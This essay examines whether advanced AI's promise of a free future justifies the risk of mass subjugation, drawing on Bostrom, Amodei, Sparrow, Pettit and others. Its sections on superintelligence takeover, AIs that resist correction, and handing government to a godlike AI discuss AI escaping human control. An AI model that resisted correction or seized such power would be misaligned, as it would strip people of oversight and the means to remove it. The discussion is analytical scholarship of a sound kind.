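# Is a free and secure long-run future worth the risk of mass subjugation?

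## The choice and the argument for taking the risk

Whether a free and secure long-run future is worth the risk of mass subjugation is a question in ethics and in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It arises when people decide whether to go ahead with a technology powerful enough to change both how they live and who rules them. Such a technology might lead to a future in which nearly everyone has abundant security and freedom for a very long time, or to mass subjugation, in which most people live under the unchecked power of a few rulers, owners or machines.

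Advanced artificial intelligence is the leading example today. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to do the work of human researchers will produce decades of technical progress in years or months. They think this could bring much longer healthy lives and enough wealth for everyone to live better than today's billionaires. One of the dangers they list is a takeover by whoever controls the most capable systems.

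Declining the technology is not safe either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues this about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The surgery might kill the patient this week, but without it the disease will eventually kill them, and the risk rises a little each month. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom expects the dangers from other technologies to grow. His calculations include the risk that AI kills everyone, but not the risk of subjugation. His point still applies to subjugation, because a world without the new technology would still have dictators, and some chance that one of them wins.

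### The two-sided prospect since 1945

The idea that one invention could free or enslave people is older than AI. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, George Orwell asked how hard the new weapon was to make. He proposed that, with some exceptions, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is costly or complex, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Muskets and rifles had helped the American and French revolutions, while tanks and bombing planes favoured the state.

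As far as Orwell could tell, only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to make the atomic bomb. He therefore expected two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, to agree tacitly never to use the bomb against each other and to rule everyone else between them. The result might be an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". He thought that a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have thrown the world back into barbarism.

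Orwell was partly right, in that the super-states formed and did not use the bomb on each other. But he did not foresee that one of them would fall apart, as *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) notes. An order that looked unshakeable in 1945 lasted less than fifty years. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts that a regime will last forever, though a weak one if the regime would have tools that the Soviet Union lacked.

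Forty years later the American engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), described a technology for building things atom by atom. His hopeful fourth chapter explains how machines that can copy themselves could turn common materials into almost any product with hardly any labour. The eleventh chapter considers what states might do with the same machines. Rulers have always needed most of their subjects as workers, but a state with self-copying machines and advanced AI would not, so it could discard people instead of controlling them. Popular discussion was also split between hope and fear, according to a Fourmilab review of one of Drexler's later books. Some people hoped for an end to scarcity, while others feared "grey goo", a runaway mass of self-copying machines, which would be an accident rather than the use of state power that worried Drexler.

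In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned about the technology his own company builds. He argued that present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that limit, and a country far ahead in AI might extend its rule to the whole world. He also feared a stand-off between several AI-armed autocracies, each secure against the others and against its own people, which is close to what Orwell described in 1945. Amodei nevertheless thought the odds were good if people act carefully. At the end of the essay, he contrasted a "beautiful society" with "slavery and destruction".

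The political philosopher Chris Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, was much less hopeful. He set aside the danger of extinction, which he found hard to judge, and feared that humanity would survive into "endless tyranny". He argued that people who want to oppose a government have to find one another, argue and make plans, and that a state that can analyse all their messages as they write them can arrest them before they act. Small private acts of courage would fail too. Some Germans hid the Nazi regime's victims in their homes, but today an extra family in the basement would alter the heating and other readings from the building's smart devices, and an AI that compared the house with its neighbours would detect the difference. Dissenters could not leave either. People who escaped slavery once founded Maroon communities on land that no state controlled, but no such land remains.

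Bertram believes that some of the loss has already happened. The French liberal Benjamin Constant counted a private sphere as part of modern liberty, and Bertram thinks Edward Snowden's disclosures about internet surveillance showed how little of that sphere is left. Bertram gives no probabilities and says he would like his fears to be unfounded. He grants that a few institutions still obstruct rulers who want to stay in power permanently, and that rulers age and die. One reader objected in the comments that Giorgia Meloni, whom Bertram names among leaders who may prove impossible to remove, has governed Italy much like any other right-wing politician. Another expects the surveillance systems to be easy to break. The second objection matters more because Bertram's case depends on those systems working, while Meloni's record bears only on the politics of this decade.

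### The terms of the decision

**Utility** is a number that represents how good an outcome is. It need not be proportional to money or any other quantity. For example, a hungry person benefits more from the first sandwich than from the fourth, even though both cost the same.

The **expected value** of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If each pound counts as one unit of utility, a raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £200 has an expected value of £2, so at £1 it is a good buy on average. A single ticket pays either £200 or nothing, but the average is a good guide for someone who enters hundreds of such raffles. Whether it is as good a guide to a gamble that humanity takes once is disputed.

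The **baseline** is what would happen if people declined the risk, including the dangers that would remain. A household considering a new boiler should compare it with another winter with the old one, including its likely breakdowns. Comparing it with a winter without breakdowns would understate the new boiler's value.

A change is **irreversible** when nobody can restore what was there before, as when someone burns the only print of a family photograph. **Lock-in** is a narrower term for fixing institutions, values or a distribution of power so that later people cannot change them. Grandparents do something similar when they leave a house in a trust that forbids its sale, binding grandchildren who never agreed to the terms. A court can sometimes break a trust, but a regime that had achieved lock-in would control the courts.

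MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast technical progress to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. To illustrate this, they imagine the twentieth century running at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within a single day would have been far riskier.

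Finally, **known odds** differ from **deep uncertainty**, where the evidence justifies no single probability. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is known to be 1 in 6. But for the chance that a baby born today will enjoy her job at forty, the evidence does not favour 40% over 70%.

Calculations about new technologies can go badly wrong even when the underlying science is good. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers were predicting one explosion from known physics, while a forecast of freedom or tyranny over centuries has to cover politics as well. In his foreword to Drexler's book, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote that social changes are as hard to foresee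 as technical ones, and he compared reasoning about the distant future to building a very tall and slender tower.

### The argument in five premises

The case for going ahead, stated in full, has five premises:

1. A free future is possible, and it could last.
2. Mass subjugation is possible, and it could last.
3. Going ahead raises the chance of both, compared with the baseline.
4. The good outweighs the bad once each is weighted by its chance.
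5. Those who decide may run the risk for everyone.

These claims are supposed to imply that the people in a position to decide may go ahead. The claim that subjugation is possible is on the list because there would be no gamble to justify without it. It does not support the conclusion, and someone who denied it would find going ahead easier to accept.

Premise 4 can be made exact. Give a middling future, something like the present continued, a utility of zero. Let G be how much better than that a free future would be, and L how much worse mass subjugation would be. Going ahead then has the higher expected value if

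(rise in the chance of a free future) × G > (rise in the chance of subjugation) × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that going ahead raises the chance of a free future from 20% to 50% and the chance of subjugation from 5% to 15%. These are increases of 30 and 10 percentage points, so premise 4 holds as long as L is less than three times G. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the gamble if they disagree about how bad subjugation would be.

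Bostrom's paper shows how much risk this way of reasoning can justify. In his simplest model, people now alive have on average 40 more years to live, or about 1,400 if superintelligence arrives safely and medicine defeats ageing. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. The model counts only existing people and assigns the bad outcome zero further years of life. If subjugation is worse than death for those who live under it, its value is negative and the tolerable risk is lower.

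### Which premise the critics reject

Bertram doubts premise 1. He thinks a society of free and equal people, which political philosophers long assumed we were moving towards, may already be out of reach. If he is right, taking the risk would not get us that society.

Other critics doubt that mass subjugation on a global scale is possible. Amodei considers two of their reasons, nuclear deterrence and technical countermeasures. He replies that a sufficiently capable AI might find nuclear submarines or disable warning satellites, and that there might never be a clear moment for a nuclear response to conquest by surveillance and propaganda. He thinks countermeasures such as defensive drones would work only for a country with comparable AI. He admits that deterrence may hold, but he does not want to risk so much on it.

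Premise 3 can be challenged in two ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book Bostrom responds to in his paper, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon. On that view, going ahead now does not improve the chance of a free future. Amodei questions the premise's other claim, that holding back would make subjugation less likely. He wrote that if one company stops, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stop, authoritarian states will continue. Holding back might then give the advantage to the governments most likely to abuse it.

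Whether Amodei's point applies depends on who is choosing. A single company may have to assume that the technology will arrive whatever it does. Humanity as a whole does not have to assume this if governments can agree to stop, but Amodei thought they could not. He did see room for a modest delay, in which democracies would deny advanced chips to autocracies and use the few years gained to build more carefully. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that preparation can change the odds, and they recommend, for instance, spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping access to the best systems open to many parties. "Going ahead" therefore covers many courses of action, and premise 3 may be true of only some of them.

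The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects premise 4 in the form Bostrom's model would give it. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to a thousand, and he complains that the model leaves out what people want for future generations. Haggstrom is disputing which numbers to put into the model, while some critics object to the method itself, either because they would give the worst outcomes extra weight or because they think nobody has probabilities reliable enough to multiply.

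Haggstrom also objects to premise 5, and this objection would hold even if the gamble were a good one. Bostrom's heart patient decides about an operation on his own body, whereas a company or government that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Haggstrom asks for informed consent, but concedes that waiting for every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He proposes that developers should obtain the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

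## What freedom and subjugation mean here

Haggstrom asks for the consent of a majority of humanity, but people could not give that consent without knowing what they were agreeing to. "Freedom" has several meanings, and a future that is free in one sense may be unfree in another.

### Three conceptions of freedom

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the most familiar account of freedom in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He described negative liberty, which people have to the extent that others do not interfere with what they might do. On this account, a neighbour who padlocks the gate to a footpath makes walkers less free, but a landslide that blocks the path does not, because nobody caused it.

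The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this leaves something out, since a person may be unhindered only because someone more powerful happens to let her. He defines freedom as the absence of domination. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to respect the affected people's interests as they themselves see them.

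Berlin compared a person's options to open doors. In a passage quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), Pettit argues that open doors are not enough for freedom if a doorkeeper can shut, jam or hide one of them and lose little by doing so.

Interference and domination can each occur without the other. A speed limit interferes with drivers, but it does not dominate them if they can challenge it in court and vote out the government that set it. A slave owner who never gives an order dominates his slaves without interfering with them.

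Some defenders of the simpler view, including Ian Carter, whom *Digital Domination* cites, reply that a master does reduce his slave's negative liberty, because he makes some combinations of actions unlikely. She can insult him on Saturday, and she can walk into town on Sunday, but she probably cannot do both. The remaining disagreement is about a master who would certainly never interfere, whatever she did. Carter's side has to accept that she loses no freedom, while Pettit holds that she is still unfree.

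In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the Indian economist Amartya Sen judges freedom by people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. A rich woman who is fasting and a woman in a famine may eat equally little, but only the rich woman could choose to eat more. On Sen's account, the landslide does make walkers less free, and so do illness and illiteracy.

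People might live in scattered farming villages with no rulers and lose half their children before the age of five. Berlin and Pettit could call them free, but on Sen's account they lack much of what makes people free. The free future in this gamble has to do well on all three accounts, because it is supposed to include abundance and security as well as the absence of masters.

### Subjugation as unchecked power

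Subjugation means living under unchecked power. Power is unchecked when the people under it have no effective way to contest its use, limit it or take it away. Subjugation is different from poverty, cruelty and inequality, though it often occurs alongside them.

A subjugated person can be rich. Ibrahim Pasha entered the household of the Ottoman sultan Suleiman as a slave and became grand vizier and one of the wealthiest men in the empire. In 1536 the sultan had him strangled, and no court could have prevented it. The imagined villagers, by contrast, are very poor, but nobody rules them.

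Cruelty depends on how someone uses power. A prison guard who beats an inmate is cruel, but his power is checked if the inmate can get him dismissed and prosecuted. A gentle slave owner may have no check on his power.

Inequality need not involve subjugation. Sparrow explains that Pettit's ideal republic can have rich and poor citizens as long as none dominates another. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. A bus driver can pass this test with a billionaire if the law protects them equally, but she may fail it if the billionaire can bribe judges.

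The extreme case of subjugation is slavery, which the sociologist Orlando Patterson defined in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". By "natally alienated" he meant that slaves had no recognised claims on their parents, children or ancestors, so an owner could sell a child away from its mother. "Dishonored" meant that they had no social standing of their own. People under a future tyranny who kept their families and their good name but had no means of resisting their rulers would be subjugated, though not slaves in Patterson's sense.

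Subjugation also has degrees. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that Pettit thinks domination varies in intensity and in how many choices it covers. "Mass subjugation" therefore covers both death camps and a comfortable life under a ruler nobody can remove. Applying the term to both does not settle how bad each would be.

### Four test cases

A slave may have a kind master who never interferes with her. Pettit compares her to a horse whose rider lets it wander with a loose rein. She is free for the present by Berlin's standard, but not by Pettit's. By Sen's, the answer is mixed, because she has many options today but cannot count on any of them next year. She may marry, for instance, but cannot be sure that her owner won't sell her husband. She is subjugated, because only her owner's character protects her.

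In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, ten World Controllers run a society that grows its children in bottles and trains them to like the jobs they will have. The society gives embryos of the lowest caste too little oxygen, so that they grow up simple enough for menial work. Adults do more or less what they want, and a drug called soma removes any remaining unhappiness.

If freedom meant only that nobody frustrates your desires, these people would be very free. Berlin rejected that version of his view because it would let a tyrant free his subjects by training them to want less. He counted the doors open to a person, including those the person has no wish to go through. Sen made a similar point about people who have adjusted to deprivation, whose contentment is poor evidence of how well they live. Pettit would point to the Controllers' power to decide how others live. Near the end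 of the novel, one Controller sends two troublemakers to an island but refuses to let a third man join them, because the Controller wants to continue an experiment. The contented population is unfree on all three accounts and clearly subjugated.

Britain in the Second World War conscripted men and women, rationed food and detained people without trial. But Parliament forced out one prime minister in May 1940, and voters removed his successor in July 1945, so most British people lost much of their negative liberty without falling under unchecked power. A government that the majority can remove may still dominate a minority. The German and Austrian refugees whom Britain interned in 1940 had no vote and little recourse to the courts.

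**Protection without a say.** *Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) describes a future in which people are "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Such a transfer of control to AI is usually called handover. Teslo found many people in San Francisco ready to accept this future. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent human disempowerment under an AI he hoped would be benevolent was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. He added that it was still better than everyone dying.

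Teslo asks what democracy could mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the system was still acting in their interests, and that a permanent transfer of control would bind later generations. If nobody can contest or remove the system, all of humanity is in the same position as the slave with a kind master.

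Here is how the cases come out:

| Case | Interference | Domination | Capability | Subjugated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind master | None | Yes | Wide but insecure | Yes |
| *Brave New World* | Slight for most adults, total in childhood | Yes | Narrow | Yes |
| Harsh, removable government | Heavy | Little, except over people without a vote or legal recourse | Reduced | Mostly not |
| Protection without a say | Perhaps none | Yes, if nobody can contest the system | Wide in private life, none in politics | Yes, on the same condition |

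OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture in which Dean Ball speaks only for himself, presents a harder case for the definition. He imagines companies that run better without people, so competition pushes owners and managers to withdraw and the economy increasingly serves machines. People might do very well out of this, or lose nearly all influence over events. Nobody need have decided on it, and there may be no single master if thousands of machine-run firms compete. Whether that is subjugation depends on whether the firms, or the machines running them, can together do as they like with people. If people cannot steer events but still control courts that protect them from arbitrary treatment, they have lost some capability but are not subjugated.

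### Sparrow's argument about friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since worked on making sure that a superintelligence would be friendly to humanity. Sparrow argues that success would not be enough. Luck sets the argument out in steps, which can be put this way:

1. We should want to be free, and nobody under domination is free.
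2. Anyone able to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, even if they never do it.
3. A superintelligence would have this ability, and we could not take it away.
4. Friendliness changes what the machine is inclined to do to us, and leaves what it is able to do as it was.
5. Therefore even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and we have strong reason not to want one.

The first two steps come from Pettit's theory. Sparrow takes the third from writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect a superintelligence to be able to defeat human attempts to limit its power. He admits he struggles to form a view on whether such machines will be built.

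Sparrow spends most effort on the fourth step, where he considers increasingly reliable kinds of friendliness. A machine that interfered only for our own good would be a benevolent dictator. A machine that asked what we wanted and then did it would be better, but Sparrow thinks we could not overthrow it, whereas citizens who reject a government's reasons can in the last resort overthrow the government. Even a machine certain never to turn on us could still do so if it wanted to. We would need a machine that could not act against our interests. Sparrow doubts that we could build one, and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might differ from ours.

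The test "it could if it wanted to" may count too much as domination. Your neighbours could enslave you if enough of them wanted to, and the philosopher Thomas Simpson has argued on similar grounds that freedom in Pettit's sense is impossible in any society. Sparrow could answer that neighbours would have to organise, and that many would refuse or report the plot. A single superintelligence would need nobody's cooperation. That seems a real difference, but relying on it makes domination depend on how strong the obstacles are. Sparrow's second step then needs a threshold, so that a power dominates us if the obstacles in its way are too weak.

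Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this must be bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God, yet many people who value freedom would like God to exist. He then imagines that humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. Luck thinks it would be better to have a superintelligence that could overrule us, and so would stop the attack, than one that could not act against our wishes and would let it go ahead. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate us "for the right reasons".

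The example shows that freedom can be worth less than preventing an atrocity. It gives much less support to permanent rule over people who aren't planning one. The example also assumes that the machine happens to have good motives, but people living under such a machine would have no independent way to confirm them. He himself is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. He compares the case with parents, who have uncontrolled power over small children, but he grants that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Parental power also shrinks as children grow up, and nothing guarantees that a machine's advantage over us would shrink.

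### Power that people can contest or revoke

A better reply accepts Pettit's standard and disputes step 3. Luck quotes a definition on which power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures reliably give the people subject to it control over its use. Greater ability alone is not domination on this definition. For example, a surgeon knows far more than her patient, but the patient can still refuse the operation.

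Central banks are the closest political example. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) explains that elected politicians give them great power but keep three checks on it: the banks have public inflation targets, their heads testify before legislators, and politicians can appoint different people. Legislators can also change a bank's mandate and sometimes do. If people kept comparable control over a superintelligent system, it could be very useful to them without ruling them.

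Rost doubts that these checks would work on something far more intelligent than its overseers. People might see the results of its decisions without being able to tell what caused them. They might not understand its explanations, and there would be no official to replace. Central bankers who explain their decisions unclearly can still lose their jobs, so one check can make up for another's weakness. The checks on a superintelligence would all weaken together, because each relies on people being able to judge the superintelligence's work.

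A shutdown switch would not be enough, since a right to override the machine is worth little if people can't exercise it. Rost argues that a machine will accept correction only if it wants to, if its design is one that no intelligence could get around, or if it is too weak to get around its controls. The first requires having already solved the problem of giving it the right motives. Nobody has demonstrated the second for machines this capable, and the third contradicts the assumption that the machine is superintelligent. He leaves open that a capable machine might decide for itself that staying correctable is wise, but people would still depend on its decision.

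Two of Rost's suggestions might help. People could divide power among several AI systems that check one another, and confine each to tasks whose results humans can judge. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to keep people in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The commentary objects that his plan also needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, which he does not know how to set or enforce.

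Versions of handover differ on this point. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats the state as a service provider and asks why robots that can collect rubbish better than people should not govern better too. He describes five arrangements, from weakest to strongest. In the first, AI soldiers are loyal to democracy rather than to any person, because soldiers loyal to a president could carry out a coup for him. Alexander calls this "Kemalist AI", which recalls the Turkish army, the self-appointed guardian of Atatürk's republic. That army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, which shows that guardians of a constitution can also seize power.

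The second arrangement lets an AI stand for president. In the third, each voter has an AI delegate trained on her opinions, and can overrule it by voting directly. If voters really could overrule their delegates, the delegates would not dominate them. The fifth, which Teslo believes Alexander prefers, leaves a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit once people have satisfied themselves that it shares their values. By the definition used here, that arrangement would subjugate people, however well they lived.

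Power is revocable in the sense that matters here only if the people under it can revoke it. The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might later hand decisions back, and sensibly recommends keeping human institutions intact in case they do. But if only the AIs can make that choice, people remain unfree until the AIs hand decisions back, just as a slave whose owner may one day free her remains a slave until he does.

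Sparrow's argument therefore holds for a superintelligence that people could not correct or remove, but not for very capable systems that they could. So some of the futures that enthusiasts describe as the gamble's prize count as subjugation. Sparrow still allows that in some circumstances we should agree to become an AI's pets, provided that we recognize this as a loss of freedom.

### Who could be free or subjugated

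Human beings may not be the only ones who could be free or subjugated, and they may not be the majority. Holden Karnofsky discusses digital people in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*. The simplest example is a computer simulation of a particular person living in a virtual environment. The simulated person would react to virtual hunger or weather as the original would to the real thing. Karnofsky thinks such people are impossible today but will probably be possible someday, and he assumes that they would be conscious and should have human rights.

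Three features would make digital people's lives unlike ours. First, anyone with the necessary equipment could copy them as easily as other software. A person could use copies to try out several careers, or an owner could turn one obedient worker into a million. Copying affects what "most" means in the definition of mass subjugation. If 10 billion humans lived freely and someone held 100 billion digital people in servitude, about 91% of all people would be subjugated.

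Second, digital people could run much faster than a human brain. At a thousand times human speed, a digital person would live through ten years of forced labour in under four days. By the time outsiders discovered the abuse, the victim might have experienced most of a lifetime of it.

Third, whoever controlled the virtual environment would control everything the person saw and felt. They could use that control to abolish hunger, disease and violence, since the software could block any physical attack. They could also use it to make escape impossible, or to return a whole community to an earlier state whenever it began to rebel. Digital people might have greater capabilities than any human has had, but they would be free in Pettit's sense only if they had secure control over the machines they ran on, or effective legal rights against whoever did.

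Digital minds might not want what humans want. A company might build willing servants that are content to be property and do not mind being switched off. Other minds might want self-determination and demand pay, legal rights and a vote. People could create these deliberately, for instance because they wanted to upload themselves or have a companion whose affection was not engineered. They might also create them by accident, if systems built for long, complicated tasks developed a desire for independence because it helped them succeed.

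A willing AI servant is like the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World*, except that its conditioning is done in software. Its contentment would not show that it was free, because somebody chose its desires to suit the owner. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if we make machines with a moral standing like ours, we should give them self-respect and the freedom to question the values we gave them. On Berlin's and Pettit's accounts, a servant loses something by serving even if it has no wish for independence. Whether that loss harms it is harder to say than for a human slave, who had other wishes to begin with.

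If minds that did want independence could copy themselves and vote, they might soon outnumber human voters, and humans could lose power through a series of decisions that each looked just. Freedom would not guarantee the new minds prosperity, because a worker who competes with her own copies may see her wages fall to the cost of the electricity and hardware she runs on.

This depends on whether a computer can have experiences or interests of its own, which is unsettled. The philosopher John Searle thought that a simulated mind would not be a real one, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. David Chalmers argues that it could be real. He imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and finds it hard to believe that your experience would fade while you kept insisting that nothing had changed. Someone who owned a billion simulated workers would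 subjugate nobody on Searle's view, but might hold more slaves than anyone in history if Chalmers is right.

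## Whether security can be had without a dominating power

Premise 1 is true only if people could be both free and secure in the long run, and that may not be possible. If new inventions let a few people kill nearly everyone else, safety might require a power strong enough to watch and stop anybody, and such a power could dominate everyone.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

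Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have asked his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a few cities would have burned, after which the police might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and shot people on the spot for owning them.

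Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something at least as bad. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

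He considers milder remedies and finds them too weak. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy the world would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. A single person might be enough with one new weapon, while another weapon might require thousands. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten, a halving covers about 6% of that range.

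That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer if the wearer does something suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to take part, because a single state that opted out to respect its citizens' privacy would endanger everyone. Policing alone would not be enough, because some inventions might give a great advantage to whichever state attacked first, and preventing that war would take an authority able to restrain states.

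Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Superintelligence might make it possible to design a doomsday device that is cheap to build, and developers racing to be first might skimp on safety. One response they mention is to prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive lead, which it could use to stabilise the world if cooperation failed. The actor might take sole control of the dangerous technology or monitor everyone else's use of it. Unless others could contest its power, it would dominate them.

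### Whether the protector would be safe

Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, nobody elsewhere could show that another system worked better.

Waiting until a black ball appears to build a surveillance system may not work, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. A government could build one early and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gained control of the system. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before it operates, and showing officials only the information they need. He also thinks that building a careful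 system in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He doesn't say whether the protection is worth the danger.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Defenders of open societies go further and argue that a surveillance state would itself be a likely cause of catastrophe. States and empires have come closest to killing on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's. A world state could provide security only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and hold back inventions that might strengthen its rivals. It would probably keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. A government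 with the power to solve a problem also may not use it. Many governments, for example, still subsidise fossil fuels although they could stop immediately.

These critics would rather speed up invention, so that defenses against dangerous technologies arrive sooner. Vaccines, masks and air filters could protect people from a new pathogen without surveillance. But speeding up all invention also makes a dangerous virus possible sooner. An attacker may need to release it only once, while a vaccine has to be distributed to billions of people after it is invented.

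Bostrom's defenders reply that the critics have turned an analysis into a recommendation. He says that surveillance has something in its favour if the hypothesis is true, which is a much weaker claim than saying we should build it. They add that a black ball is by definition something that ordinary protection fails to stop, so a threat that masks and vaccines could stop would not be one. Controls might also cover only a few fields, or last only through a dangerous period.

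The defenders read Bostrom correctly, but their last suggestion assumes that people could take the powers back from a state used to having them, and nobody has shown how. The point about definitions also limits their argument, because it makes surveillance necessary only for inventions against which no other defence works, and nobody knows whether there will be any.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, raises a different worry, that tyranny may create the people the surveillance is supposed to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death in the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and people turn to mass violence in free countries too. But if the effect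 is real, a harsher state would have to catch more would-be destroyers and would provide less safety than it promised.

### Extinction risk against tyranny risk

Central control may make extinction less likely and lasting tyranny more likely. Spreading power widely may do the reverse, since more people could build or release something deadly but nobody could easily rule everyone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a worldwide monitoring system would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% and raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 2% to 6%. If the two outcomes cannot both happen, the chance of avoiding both rises from 88% to 89%. Someone who thought both outcomes equally bad would accept the system.

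Suppose extinction is a loss of 100 and tyranny a loss of T, each compared with a future that avoids both. The expected loss is 10 + 0.02T without the system and 5 + 0.06T with it. The two are equal when T is 125.

| Loss from tyranny (extinction = 100) | Expected loss without the system | Expected loss with it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 8 | Accept |
| 100 | 12 | 11 | Accept |
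| 125 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Equal |
| 200 | 14 | 17 | Refuse |

On these figures, the system is worth having unless tyranny is more than a quarter worse than extinction.

Small errors in the estimates can also reverse the result. If T is 100, the expected loss is 11 with the system and 12 without it. But if the risk of tyranny rises to 8%, the expected loss with the system is 13, and refusing it is better. If Ćirković is right that repression produces more would-be destroyers, the risk of extinction might fall only to 7%, which also gives an expected loss of 13, even if the risk of tyranny rises only to 6%.

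Dispersing power does not always protect people from subjugation, either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that countries competing fiercely for business might drop their protections for digital workers, because any country that kept them would lose business. If digital minds have interests, millions of owners could hold them in servitude without any central tyrant, and only an agreement among the competing countries could stop it. A measure that weakens central authority might therefore increase the risks of both insecurity and subjugation.

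### Developing defences first

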